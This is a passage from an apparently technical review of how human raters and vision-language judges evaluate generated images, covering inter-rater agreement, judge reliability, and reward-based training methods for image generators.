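For some attributes, raters can work out an answer. In *GenScale*, Li, Whitton and colleagues (2026) studied whether objects in generated images have plausible sizes relative to each other. Nine raters saw each image with the real lengths of two objects and rated the size of the second object on a five-point scale from far too small to far too large. The rubric defines the middle point as an error of up to about 20 per cent, the points on either side of it as an error of 20 to 60 per cent, and the two ends as anything larger.

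Alpha for object size was 0.617 over 527 pairs of objects. A single rater gave exactly the same score as the consensus of the others 58 per cent of the time, and came within one point of it 93 per cent of the time. This alpha is much higher than the designers' 0.248, but the two are not directly comparable, because the one for object size takes the order of the scale into account and gives less weight to small disagreements. Surprisingly, raters who had the real measurements and numerical limits did not agree more, though they still had to allow for perspective and partly hidden objects.

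How easily raters can check an attribute also depends on the image and the prompt. Otani and colleagues obtained an alpha of 0.48 when raters judged how well images matched ordinary photo captions, but only 0.19 with DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts that includes rare words and misspellings. Wiles and colleagues found a similar problem with prompts such as "a futuristic sculpture", where annotators must first decide what counts as futuristic.

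Raters may also disagree about whether a criterion applies at all. Parthasarathy and colleagues found the lowest agreement for style and artefacts, which they attribute to raters often marking these attributes "not relevant". Only one person rated each pair of images, so their alpha measures agreement about the generators, not about single images. The problem is greater in the painting tree of Meng and colleagues, because its criteria depend on the type of composition. If one painter thinks a composition radiates from a centre and another does not, they will answer different questions about the same picture.

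### When one impression colours every score

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of something affects their scores for its separate attributes. Someone charmed by the light in a portrait may also give it a good mark for anatomy without looking closely at the hands.

Halo effects can make agreement look better or worse than it is. If most raters like the same portrait, they will all give it high marks for anatomy, and alpha for anatomy will rise even if nobody checked details such as the number of fingers. If the raters have different tastes, a single disagreement about the portrait will affect the scores for every attribute, and several attributes will seem unreliable.

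Parthasarathy and colleagues found that people's overall ratings correlated strongly with their ratings of most attributes, but not with those for the presence of the requested objects. This pattern fits a halo effect but does not prove one. Raters can easily check whether a dog is in the picture, so a general impression has little room to influence their answer. But they can also check composition, which in this study included where objects are placed, yet its ratings correlated strongly with the overall ones. Another possible explanation for the correlations is that good generators do better on most attributes at once.

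Collecting several ratings per image would help to separate these explanations. Suppose one person's scores for colour and anatomy correlate at 0.6, but one person's colour scores and another's anatomy scores correlate at only 0.2. The pictures are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the raters. This method misses a halo effect that all raters share. To detect one, researchers could change only the colours of a portrait and ask new raters to score its anatomy. If the anatomy scores rise, the colours have influenced them.

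The practical remedy is to have different people judge different attributes, as Li, Wang and colleagues did with their photographs. This takes more work because several people have to look at every image.

### Professionals and crowd workers

Low agreement may come from inattention as much as from taste. Otani and colleagues kept the more exact instructions and changed only who could take part. The table shows the results for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, where "Master" is a status that the site gives to workers with good records:

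| Who could take part | Alpha, realism | Alpha, match | Median time per image | Average realism of generated images (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 seconds | 3.81 |
| Experienced, in English-speaking countries | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 seconds | 2.83 |
| The same, after a short test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 seconds | 2.71 |
| Masters | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 seconds | 2.65 |

The choice of workers changed agreement at least as much as the wording did. It also changed the results, as the least selectively recruited group worked fastest and rated the generated images much more realistic than the other groups did. Researchers who see a low alpha should rule out careless work before attributing the low agreement to differences in taste. Readers often lack the information to check this. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, and none of the 20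 that included human evaluation reported agreement between annotators.

The Masters' alpha of 0.53 is about twice that of the professional designers, but the Masters were separating photographs from the output of an early version of Stable Diffusion, while the designers were choosing between screens generated by two strong models. The difference in alpha therefore doesn't show that crowd workers are better judges. Ma and colleagues screened annotators against the verdicts of professional artists, who reached a "convergence rate" of 80 per cent. That seems higher than the designers' 62.4 per cent, but Ma and colleagues do not give a formula for convergence, and the artists' pairs may have been easier to judge.

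Parthasarathy and colleagues had AI researchers and college students rate the same images for part of their data. The two groups' ratings correlated between 0.75 and 0.88, depending on the attribute, while kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.70. Kappa can be lower because it requires the same scores, whereas correlation only requires scores that rise and fall together. The students' ratings were a reasonable substitute for the researchers', at least for ranking. Neither group had professional training in art, so the result does not show that students could replace painters.

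### High agreement through selection

Datasets can also reach high agreement by leaving out the images and people that would lower it. Ma and colleagues set a threshold of 90 per cent agreement among the annotators of each pair, and trained their reward model only on pairs with a confidence of 95 per cent or more. This confidence can be higher than the share of annotators who agreed. One pair with a vote of eight to one, or 89 per cent agreement, has a confidence of 98 per cent.

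A simplified example shows what such a threshold does. Suppose that nine people judge each pair and researchers keep only unanimous votes:

| Share of people who prefer image A | Chance that nine people agree |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1% |
| 75% | 8% |
| 95% | 63% |

People agree perfectly on the remaining pairs because the researchers mostly kept those with an obvious winner, not because anyone changed their mind. A pair with a three-to-one vote, typical of the designers in *DesignPref*, would rarely be kept.

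Ma and colleagues also selected their annotators, by screening them against the artists' verdicts. Such screening excludes careless people, but also careful people with unusual taste. Average convergence in the resulting dataset was 76.5 per cent, against 59.9 per cent in the older dataset of Wu and colleagues. Ma and colleagues present the increase as a sign of better annotation, but part of it may come from easier comparisons, because the new dataset also pairs high-quality photographs and images from recent generators with the output of much older models.

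*HPSv3++* filters its data at three points. Annotators looked at six images of the same prompt and picked the best and the worst on each axis. If they could not tell the images apart, the researchers discarded the group. The researchers also dropped the four middle images, so each remaining pair shows the widest gap that the annotators saw. Finally, two models checked the human choice, and the researchers deleted the pair if both models disagreed with that choice. Together with the removal of duplicates and bad prompts, this eliminated about 47,000 of 164,000 aesthetic pairs and 50,000 of 145,000 prompt-following pairs.

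The last check will catch many mistakes, but if an annotator notices a subtle fault that neither model can detect, it will also remove that observation as an error. A reward model that uses the remaining data is then trained on few examples of the distinctions a developer might hire an expert to make.

Wiles and colleagues were more open about selection, reporting results both for all prompts and for only those on which annotators agreed well. About half of the existing prompts and nearly three quarters of the new ones qualified. Side-by-side comparisons were not used in the selection. Agreement on them was only slightly higher for the selected prompts, rising from 0.45 to 0.47 for the existing prompts and from 0.49 to 0.54 for the new ones. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that the subset may be easier and may leave out meaningful prompts. Because they published both sets of results, readers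 can see how much a conclusion depends on the easy cases.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Annotators can agree with one another and still be wrong. An appendix by Ma and colleagues describes a pair containing a real photograph and an image from Stable Diffusion 3. At least 18 of the 19 annotators took the photograph for the synthetic image, after an average of less than six seconds. The pair has a confidence of 0.95, which is high enough to pass the threshold for training. The label may accurately record which image people find more convincing, but it is wrong about which image is real, and the level of agreement does not reveal the error. Adding another 19 annotators would probably only make the wrong answer look more certain.

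Shared expectations can produce the same kind of error in automatic judges. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, built pairs of images in which the correct one looks unusual and the wrong one looks typical. One prompt describes a pond with an animal beside it and a single small branch behind. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, and the other shows a cat but gets the branch wrong. Many widely used automatic measures often preferred the typical image, while people were more faithful to the prompt. Two judges that both choose the cat have a raw agreement of 1, so a researcher who looked only at agreement would miss their shared error.

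Experts can share expectations too, so painters from one school might all mark an unfamiliar composition as unbalanced. Where a correct answer exists, researchers can detect such errors by mixing in images whose answer they already know. Parthasarathy and colleagues tested judgements of anatomy this way, using rendered bodies with impossible joints. The method doesn't work for visual rhythm, because nobody can render a painting with a known amount of it.

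## Can a model apply the experts' rubric for them?

Experts need to write a rubric only once, but someone then has to apply it to every image used in training. Wang and colleagues trained their skin-disease generator on 1,024 pairs of images, which required 10,240 yes-or-no answers at five criteria per image. The generator also produced new images in each of 128 rounds, so a dermatologist would have had to mark a new batch every time. Reinforcement learning needs many more answers, which Kao and colleagues put at 800,000 for a run with 10,000 prompts, four images per prompt and 20 criteria. These projects therefore left the labelling to a model, as did the painting project of Meng and colleagues.

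Having a model apply the rubric adds another source of error, because the model may misread the criteria or the image. Suppose a careful person applying a yes-or-no criterion gives the expert's answer 90 per cent of the time, and a model gives that person's answer 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the model matches the expert 82 per cent of the time: 81 per cent where neither goes wrong, and 1 per cent where the two errors cancel out. A model's errors are also likely to recur. A tired dermatologist may miss a pale ring in one photograph and see it in the next, but a model that doesn't recognise pale rings will miss them throughout the dataset, even when asked again.

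### Checking the painting labels

Meng and colleagues tested their labelling agent on 100 paintings, chosen at random from those with complex annotations. Ten people aged 20 to 30 examined the labels and recorded which ones really applied. The researchers then calculated:

accuracy = labels the reviewers confirmed / labels the agent gave

The overall result was 88.71 per cent, with clear differences between the dimensions of the rubric:

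| Dimension | Labels confirmed |
|---|---|
| Colour relationships | 96.18% |
| Light and shadow | 94.49% |
| Perspective and space | 91.93% |
| Edge relationships | 91.44% |
| Brushwork and texture | 89.29% |
| Composition | 88.93% |
| Shape and form | 81.96% |

This formula counts wrong labels but not missing ones. Imagine a painting that deserves ten labels, and two agents that label it:

| | Labels given | Labels confirmed | Accuracy | Share of the ten labels found |
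|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent | 4 | 4 | 100% | 40% |
| Thorough agent | 10 | 9 | 90% | 90% |

The cautious agent gets the higher accuracy even though it misses six labels, because accuracy here means precision, the percentage of the labels an agent assigns that are correct. The painting study reports only precision and omits recall, the percentage of all the correct labels that an agent finds.

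Meng and colleagues argue that correct labels matter more for their method than complete ones. That is reasonable for training, where a wrong label pushes the generator in the wrong direction and a missing one only leaves something untaught. The argument is less convincing for evaluation, because the same agent counts the faults in the generated images, and every fault it misses makes a picture look better than it is. The check also covered only paintings from the dataset, so it doesn't show how well the agent labels generated images, which may have faults that painters rarely produce.

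The percentages also combine merits and faults. If four-fifths of the labels were merits and the agent got 95 per cent of those right, it could get more than a third of the faults wrong and still score nearly 89 per cent overall. Faults are probably harder to label, because the agent has to recognise a circular composition, for example, before it can detect that nothing breaks the circle.

The study does not report the reviewers' background in art or how much they agreed with one another. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that people interpret aesthetic attributes subjectively, so the low figure for shape and form could mean that the agent often misjudges shapes or that people disagree about them. Having two reviewers label the same paintings independently, without seeing the agent's labels, would help distinguish these explanations and reveal what the agent had missed.

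### GPT-4o and the dermatologist's checklists

In the skin-disease project, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the images. It received the checklist for the requested disease and an instruction to return only a list of five ones and zeros, with 1 for each criterion the image satisfied. GPT-4o gave no reasons, so a zero for texture could mean either that it found the texture wrong or that it could not make out the texture at all.

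The format also had no option for "cannot tell", so GPT-4o had to judge even criteria that no photograph can show, such as firmness when pressed. Raters can differ greatly in how often they use such an option. When Vu and colleagues offered it to two raters in a study of image comparisons, one used it for 0.8 per cent of the questions and the other for 30.2 per cent.

Wang and colleagues intended experts to oversee GPT-4o's answers during training, but neither their paper nor its appendices report how often the experts corrected an answer or how closely GPT-4o agreed with clinicians. To protect patients' privacy, the researchers sent GPT-4o only synthetic images, so they could not do the simple check of whether real photographs with a known diagnosis pass the checklist for that disease.

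Some indirect evidence suggests that GPT-4o's answers were useful. Medical experts applied the same checklists to 200 images from each version of the generator and found that images from the versions trained on GPT-4o's answers met more criteria. But the answers could have been right often enough to improve the generator and still been unreliable for one of the five headings. If GPT-4o had marked the same images, the researchers could have compared its answers with the experts' 1,000 yes-or-no answers per version, calculated kappa for each heading, and dropped any heading that GPT-4o could not judge.

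### Which criteria do judges apply well?

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 tested vision-language judges on separate criteria. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, asked 23 models questions about generated images and real photographs, covering 38 sub-dimensions. Fifteen trained annotators wrote the questions and answers and checked one another's work. Five other experts then took the test to provide a human baseline. The table shows some of the results, with the expert who scored highest in each broad group of criteria:

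| Criterion | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-32B | Best expert | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main objects | 90% | 94% | 86% | 94% | 86% | 31% |
| Number of objects | 73% | 92% | 77% | 92% | 88% | 23% |
| Real or generated | 82% | 84% | 64% | 76% | 68% | 52% |
| Technical quality | 43% | 59% | 56% | 82% | 63% | 35% |
| Aesthetics | 46% | 51% | 44% | 74% | 67% | 48% |

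All four models recognised the main objects well, but two were clearly worse at counting. On aesthetics, the three commercial models did about as well as random guessing, while Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, beat the expert.

Qwen's score measures agreement with one group's view of aesthetics, so it does not prove that Qwen has better taste. The annotators supplied the correct answers, and an independent expert matched only 67 per cent of them. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 91 aesthetic questions. On a test that size, Qwen's lead over the expert would be six questions, which could be luck, but its lead over Gemini would be 21.

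A judge that is strong on one part of a rubric can be weak on another. Gemini ranked first of the 23 models at judging what images show and whether they are authentic, but 17th at judging quality. A developer might therefore get better labels by using different judges for different attributes. Training can also improve a judge. Zhao and colleagues trained Ovis2.5-9B, a small open model, on other questions from the benchmark, and its score on aesthetics rose from 71 to 80 per cent, presumably because it learned the annotators' standards.

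Vu and colleagues tested 21 judges on their 309 questions about figures in computer vision papers. A judge saw two to four outputs side by side and had to choose the best one on a named criterion. The answer counted as correct if it matched the winner claimed in the paper the figure came from.

| Criteria | Questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of 21 judges | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object form | 143 | 76% | 59% | 32% |
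| Image appearance | 39 | 69% | 59% | 30% |
| Match with the prompt | 22 | 77% | 55% | 31% |
| Scene layout | 8 | 62% | 52% | 41% |
| Fidelity to a reference image | 66 | 59% | 50% | 33% |
| Relations between things | 31 | 52% | 46% | 35% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 68.6 per cent, against 32.2 per cent for chance. Judges did best on the form of objects and on general appearance, including blur and colour, and worst on relations, such as whether two objects touch correctly. There were too few questions about scene layout to say much about it.

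Scores for reference fidelity were low partly because the standard test did not show the judges the reference image. When Vu and colleagues added it, four of the six judges they retested improved by 5 to 10 points, and GPT-5.3-codex gained the most. The smallest judge got worse, perhaps because the extra images made the task harder for it. Even with the reference, all six were still weaker on this criterion than on object form.

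With a score of 68.6 per cent, the best judge agreed with the authors about as often as two people with experience in computer vision did. The two people answered 126 of the questions. On the 88 where both made a choice, they picked the authors' winner 62.5 and 68.2 per cent of the time, and agreed with each other 70.5 per cent of the time (κ = 0.59). But on the 47 questions where both people agreed with the authors, the judge still chose a different image about one time in five.

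### Does the judge follow the criterion?

A judge can give the right answer without using the criterion. Vu and colleagues tested this by replacing each question with "Which output is better overall?" The six judges kept between 86 and 97 per cent of their accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 70.9 to 63.8 per cent, while that of one of the smaller judges fell only from 53.7 to 52.1. When the researchers replaced the images with blank tiles, accuracy fell to about chance, so the judges relied on the images.

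This looks like the halo effect in human raters. If a model's labels for brushwork, edges and lighting mostly reflect one general impression of the image, they will add little to an overall judgement.

But the test can't establish this, because the correct output always comes from the paper's own method, which is often better in several ways at once. Even a judge that followed the criterion perfectly might give the same answer to both questions. Vu and colleagues suggest a better test, in which each output is better on a different criterion. The pair of images that Meng and colleagues describe would work for this test, because a judge that follows the criteria should choose one for its focal point and the other for its edges.

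Model judges may also answer according to what a picture would normally show. For each question, Zhao and colleagues recorded both the correct answer for the image and the answer the prompt called for. The models never saw the prompt, but on average they were 10 points less accurate when the two answers differed. In 89 per cent of their errors on these questions, they gave the answer the prompt called for.

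That last figure overstates the problem. About two-thirds of the benchmark's questions have only two possible answers, so when the image doesn't match the prompt, any wrong answer to them must be the one that fits the prompt. The drop in accuracy is better evidence, although Zhao and colleagues point out that the mismatched cases may be harder. If judges do answer from expectation rather than from the image, they will tend to miss malformed hands and other faults that a rubric is supposed to catch.

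Adding more judges will not necessarily correct such errors. On ten questions in the study by Vu and colleagues, none of the 21 judges chose the authors' winner. On a typical one of these, 17 judges agreed on another image. The authors may sometimes have been wrong, since the human raters saw six of these questions, and on four of the six at least one rater sided with the judges.

### Scoring one image or comparing two

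How a developer asks a model for a judgement can matter as much as which model they ask. When Kao and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B no rubric, it agreed with people on 59.4 per cent of the MMRB2 pairs if it saw both images together, but on only 26.5 per cent if it scored each image separately.

Most of the failures on single images were ties. Counting each tie as half right raises the figure to 58.0 per cent, and the share of ties follows from the difference:

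ties = 2 × (58.0 − 26.5) = 63 per cent

The judge therefore ranked 26.5 per cent of the pairs correctly and about 10.5 per cent wrongly, and could not separate the rest. The same calculation for two stronger judges gives:

| Judge | Single images: correct | Ties | Wrong | Correct with ties as half | Two images together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5% | 63% | 10.5% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
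| Qwen3-VL-32B | 22.4% | 69% | 8.6% | 56.9% | 64.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 36.6% | 51% | 12.4% | 62.1% | 70.8% |

Ties explain nearly all of the gap for the smallest judge. For the other two, a gap of 7 to 9 points remains, so they seem to do better when shown the images together. As with people, comparing two images may be easier for them than scoring single ones consistently.

GPT-4o's checklist answers caused a similar difficulty. Of the 1,024 pairs in the skin-disease project, 397 had a single winner, 295 had two winners and 332 had two losers. More than 60 per cent of the pairs therefore had no preferred image, partly because Wang and colleagues counted two low-scoring images as two losers even if one had met more criteria.

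Finer scores, such as the yes probabilities that Kao and colleagues use with their learned criteria, can break ties. If two images both get a yes for clear edges, with probabilities of 0.83 and 0.79, the first scores higher. It is still unclear what this gap means. The first image may have clearer edges, or its edges may just be easier for the judge to assess.

Direct comparison has its own weakness, because the order of the images can change the answer. Vu and colleagues rotated the options in each question so that every image appeared in every position. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same image in every order on 64.7 per cent of the questions. The smallest judge did so on only 20.4 per cent, not far above the 13.8 per cent expected by chance. Training the smallest judge on examples in every rotated order raised its accuracy on a separate test from 50.4 to 61.0 per cent. Even after this training,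 it did no worse when the question left out the criterion.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly when a generator produces many images per prompt. Kao and colleagues generate 24. A judge that scores each image on 20 criteria would give 480 answers. Comparing every pair on every criterion would take 5,520 answers, or twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

The better method also depends on the criterion. Comparing two pictures works well for a quality like visual rhythm, which has no obvious unit. It works less well for the dermatologist's checklists, because one picture can rank above the other even if neither shows the disease.

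## How do rubric labels change what a generator produces?

Suppose a generator makes two portraits from the same prompt, and a judge scores each from 1 to 5 on three attributes:

| | Composition | Colour | Hands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.33 |
| Image B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |

Image A has the higher average, so training on the average pushes the generator towards pictures like A, including the deformed hands. The judge recorded that the hands were bad, but averaging loses that information. Researchers have tried several ways to keep more of the rubric, and each treats these two portraits differently.

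### One score for the whole image

The simplest method adds up the attribute scores, with or without weights, and uses the total as the reward in reinforcement learning. What counts is how an image compares with others from the same prompt. *RubricRL* uses a common formula for this, from a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

advantage = (image's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

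Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. In a group of only A and B, A has an advantage of 0.71 and B has −0.71. The advantages would be the same if A scored two points higher than B instead of a third of a point, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap.

A diffusion model needs a further step to turn the advantage into a change in its predictions. Ban and colleagues use a method called DiffusionNFT, as does *RubricRL* for its diffusion models. It converts the advantage into a number q between 0 and 1, where 0.5 stands for an average image. A gets about 0.57 and B about 0.43. The program then adds noise to the image and compares two mixtures of the old and new generators' predictions with the correct direction v, which leads from the noise towards that image:

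v₊ = (1 − b) × v_old + b × v_new

v₋ = (1 + b) × v_old − b × v_new

loss = q × ‖v₊ − v‖² + (1 − q) × ‖v₋ − v‖²

The constant b sets the weight of the new prediction. The first term pulls the new prediction towards the image, and the second pushes it away, because v₋ moves away from v_old whenever v_new moves towards the image. At q = 0.5 the two cancel out, and above 0.5 the pull towards the image is stronger. The direction v leads to the whole of image A, so the loss cannot pull towards the composition and away from the hands.

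However, the generator learns from many images, not from one pair. If it also produces a version of A with good hands, scoring 5, 4 and 5, that version gets a much higher reward, so an average also favours good hands. The problem is worse when merits and faults often occur together. For example, lively poses might improve the composition but make hands harder to draw.

Changing the weights can reverse the result for A and B. If composition and colour each have a weight of 1, B wins when hands have a weight above 1.5. Training then pushes the generator away from A, even though A has better composition and colour.

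Weights can also change without anyone choosing them. Ban and colleagues put each part of the reward on a common scale by subtracting its average over the batch and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the average is 3 for every attribute in the example, and the standard deviation is 1 for composition and colour but 0.5 for hands. A then scores 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, and B scores 0. B wins because the scores for hands vary half as much in this batch, so each point counts double. This scaling prevents a part with large numbers from dominating the total, but the weight it gives hands doesn't depend on how much an expert cares about them.

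*VIBE* (2026), which describes an image editor that follows written instructions, rejects both weighted sums and geometric means for choosing the winner of a pair. It argues that such formulas often fail to reconcile conflicting aims, such as beauty and following the instruction. A geometric mean multiplies the scores before taking a root, so one very low score pulls the result down more. In the example, it gives A 2.71 and B 3, which reverses the winner, but either formula still ranks one whole portrait above the other.

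### Keeping only pairs without a conflict

Xu, Huang and colleagues leave out pairs like A and B. They call their method multi-objective preference optimisation in the preprint and multi-dimensional preference optimisation in the published version. It uses the answers to the *VisionReward* questions as follows:

1. The generator makes several images for each prompt.
2. The judge answers the questions for every image, and a program adds up the weights of the yes answers within each dimension.
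3. The program looks for pairs in which one image dominates the other, meaning that it scores at least as high on every dimension.
4. Diffusion-DPO trains the generator on those pairs, with the dominating image as the winner.

A is better on composition and colour and B is better on hands, so neither dominates the other and the program discards the pair. If A were paired with an image scoring 4, 4 and 1, the program would keep the pair, with A as the winner. Both of those images have bad hands, so the comparison does little to encourage or discourage bad hands. An image with deformed hands can therefore win only against images whose hands are no better.

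In their main image experiment, Xu, Huang and colleagues generated eight images for each of 63,165 prompts, which gives 28 pairs per prompt and almost 1.77 million pairs in total. They kept 760,000, or 43 per cent. If the five dimensions were independent and never tied, one image would dominate the other in about one pair in 16. The much higher figure suggests that good scores tend to occur together, that ties are common, or both. Ties are likely because many of the questions have a weight of zero.

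Xu, Huang and colleagues also state the rule in a way that lets two images with identical scores dominate each other, so either could be the winner. The usual definition, which *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives in full, prevents this by also requiring the winner to be strictly better on at least one dimension.

Conflicts can remain within a dimension because its score is a weighted sum. The fidelity dimension in *VisionReward* covers both fine detail and human figures, so an image with worse hands can score higher on fidelity if its details are better. Applying the rule to all 18 sub-dimensions would catch more of these cases but discard more pairs. Xu, Huang and colleagues compared the options on videos and chose the broad dimensions.

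With this rule, nobody has to decide how many points of composition make up for a point of hands. But an expert may have a clear opinion about that. If a painter chooses B over A because the hands matter more here than the composition, the rule discards that judgement. The remaining pairs are also the easier ones, since the winner is at least as good in every listed respect.

### Using the conflicting pairs

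Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, argue that discarding conflicting pairs wastes data. They also object to ordinary DPO, because training on an overall winner pushes the generator away from whatever the loser did better. Their solution is to tell the generator who won on each attribute. For A against B the label is "win, win, lose", and for B against A it is "lose, lose, win". Applied to this pair, their loss is:

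loss = −log sigmoid( r(A | win, win, lose) − r(B | win, win, lose) ) − log sigmoid( r(B | lose, lose, win) − r(A | lose, lose, win) )

Here r is the reward implied by DPO, β × log(p/p_ref), and the new generator takes the label as an extra input. The generator should make A more likely than B when given the first label, and less likely when given the second. A's hands therefore count as a loss even in the half of the formula where A is the preferred image.

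After training, a user can ask for a win on every attribute. The pair of A and B contains no example of this, so the generator has to combine what it learned separately about each attribute. During training, Jang and colleagues randomly replace some outcomes with a tie, mainly to stop easy attributes from crowding out hard ones. This also produces simpler labels such as "win, tie, tie", which may help the generator tell the attributes apart. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a real network may separate them only approximately. The labels are also relative, so hands that score 2 win against hands that score 1 even though both are bad.

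Ba and colleagues use the conflicting images as targets. They compare images by the scores of different reward models rather than the attributes of a rubric, but the method works the same way for the portraits. For each prompt, they collect the images that no other image dominates, called the Pareto front. A and B are both on it if no other image dominates them. They then use optimal transport to match the weaker images with targets in the way that minimizes the total squared distance between their scores.

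Suppose the same prompt also produced image C, with scores of 2, 3 and 1, and image D, with scores of 3, 3 and 1. Matching C with B and D with A gives a total of 5 + 5 = 10. Matching C with A and D with B gives 10 + 4 = 14, so the procedure chooses the first matching, which has the lower total. Training then moves images like C towards B's better hands and images like D towards A's composition and colour. It does not improve D's hands, because A's are equally bad. The front contains every undominated compromise, including some that an expert would reject at once.

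Ba and colleagues build a separate front for each prompt because the highest score an image can reach varies between prompts. They argue that if training requires the same high score for every prompt, the generator can reach it on some prompts only by exploiting the reward model.

### Learning merits and faults separately

Meng and colleagues' method, complex preference optimisation, uses a single labelled painting rather than comparing two. A second, auxiliary model supplies two directions from that painting, one towards its merits and away from its faults, and the other towards the painting with its faults.

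The first stage trains this auxiliary model with the ordinary loss. The model receives a noisy painting, a description of the content, and the positive and negative labels, and learns to predict the noise. It learns what paintings with those labels look like, but not that some labels are good and others bad.

In the second stage the auxiliary model no longer changes. A program adds noise to a painting and asks the model for several predictions, each with different text. Writing ε₁ for the auxiliary model's prediction and slightly rearranging the published formulas, the preferred prediction z_w and the dispreferred prediction z_l are:

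z_w = ε₁(negative labels) + ω × [ ε₁(content, positive labels) − ε₁(negative labels) ]

z_l = ε₁(no text) + ω × [ ε₁(content, positive labels, negative labels) − ε₁(no text) ]

The number ω controls how far each prediction goes, and Meng and colleagues set it to 2. The preferred prediction starts from what the model predicts for the faults alone and goes twice the distance to what it predicts for the content and merits. This overshoot exaggerates the difference between the two. The dispreferred prediction works the same way, but starts from what the model predicts with no text and goes towards what it predicts for the full description of the painting, faults included. Image generators commonly use the same technique, known as classifier-free guidance, to make pictures follow the prompt more closely.

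The dispreferred prediction includes the positive labels because a fault often makes no sense without the merit it belongs to, as with the closed circle. But the preferred prediction starts from the negative labels alone, so the same objection applies there.

The generator sees the same noisy painting but only the description of its content. Its prediction is ε_θ, and ε_ref is the prediction of its frozen original. The loss is:

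loss = −log sigmoid( −k × [ (‖z_w − ε_θ‖² − ‖z_w − ε_ref‖²) − (‖z_l − ε_θ‖² − ‖z_l − ε_ref‖²) ] )

The first pair of terms measures how much farther the generator is from the preferred prediction than the original was, so it is negative if the generator has moved closer. The second pair does the same for the dispreferred prediction. The loss falls when the first pair gets smaller or the second gets larger, and the positive constant k sets how strongly these changes affect it. This is the Diffusion-DPO loss, except that both targets come from the same noisy painting. Diffusion-DPO uses a winning and a losing image, each with its own random noise as the target.

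If A and B were labelled paintings, A would have positive labels for composition and colour and a negative label for the hands. The preferred prediction would point towards A's composition and colour and away from bad hands. B would have its own pair of predictions, and training would not require deciding which portrait is better. Once trained, the generator needs no labels from the user.

### Why the negative term causes trouble

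Meng and colleagues found that training with this loss was unstable. The part that pushes the generator away from the dispreferred prediction came to dominate, while the part that pulls it towards the preferred one did not reliably settle.

A simplified case with single numbers shows why. Let the preferred prediction be 4 and the dispreferred one 1, and let the generator start at 2. The strength of each force is twice the distance to the number in question, leaving aside a factor that applies equally to both:

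| Generator's prediction | Pull towards 4 | Original push away from 1 | Rescaled push away from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The pull weakens as the generator approaches 4, as it should, but the push gets stronger as the generator moves away from 1. At 4 the pull is zero and the push is 6, so the generator overshoots. The two original forces add up to 6 at every point, so they don't stop the generator at 4. The sigmoid eventually weakens both forces, but only after the generator has moved a long way in the desired direction.

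The solution keeps the direction of the push and changes its strength. Meng and colleagues replace the dispreferred prediction with a new target on the far side of the generator's own prediction:

z_new = ε_θ + ‖ε_θ − z_w‖ × (ε_θ − z_l) / ‖ε_θ − z_l‖

The fraction is a step of length 1 directly away from the dispreferred prediction. Multiplying it by the distance to the preferred prediction makes the push as strong as the pull. The loss now draws the generator towards z_new instead of pushing it away from z_l, so the minus sign in front of the second pair of terms becomes a plus. The program also treats z_new as fixed when it calculates each update, because otherwise the generator could influence its own target.

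With this change, both forces fade as the generator reaches the preferred prediction. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the method still falls short of their aim of moving the generator closer to the preferred prediction and further from the dispreferred one at the same time.

### How well does the auxiliary model know the faults?

The generator learns from an auxiliary model's predictions, not directly from the labels, and Meng and colleagues describe this as a limitation. If the auxiliary model is poor at recognizing a fault, its predictions will do little to help the generator avoid it.

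To test the model, they generated images and measured how much the labels of those images overlapped with the labels in the text. An overlap of 1 means the two lists are identical, and 0 means they share no labels.

| How they used the labels | Overlap, positive labels | Overlap, negative labels |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the merits, steered away from the faults | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Asked for the merits only | 0.66 | 0.40 |
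| Asked for both merits and faults | 0.65 | 0.43 |

Meng and colleagues take this as evidence that the model expresses merits and suppresses faults. The figures for merits support that claim, but those for faults are much less convincing, because asking for a fault produced only slightly more overlap than steering away from it. Steering away from faults seems to have helped mainly by bringing out the merits, so the generator may learn more from the rubric's merits than from its faults.

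The method also doesn't account for how severe a fault is. All the labels enter as text, so a slightly blurred edge and a ruined face each count as one label. Training uses collected paintings rather than the generator's own output, so it can only teach the generator to avoid faults that occur in those paintings, and six-fingered hands are probably rare among them.

### A new checklist for every prompt

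The methods described so far start from a fixed list of attributes. *RubricRL* has OpenAI's o4-mini write a new list for each prompt. The model receives the prompt and a set of categories, which developers can edit, and it may add categories of its own. *RubricRL* queries the model several times, changing the order of the categories because the order can influence what the model writes, and collects the criteria from every query.

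The model then picks the ten most important criteria. Its instructions call for six or seven on whether the image matches the prompt and three or four on visual quality. In the example given to the model, the prompt is for a white cat playing football with a brown dog in a striped sweater. The criteria include exactly one white cat, exactly one brown dog, the pattern on the sweater, the dog's action, a suitable background and no rendering errors.

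For each generated image, o4-mini answers one criterion at a time, and the reward is the plain average of its ones and zeros:

R = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y₁₀) / 10

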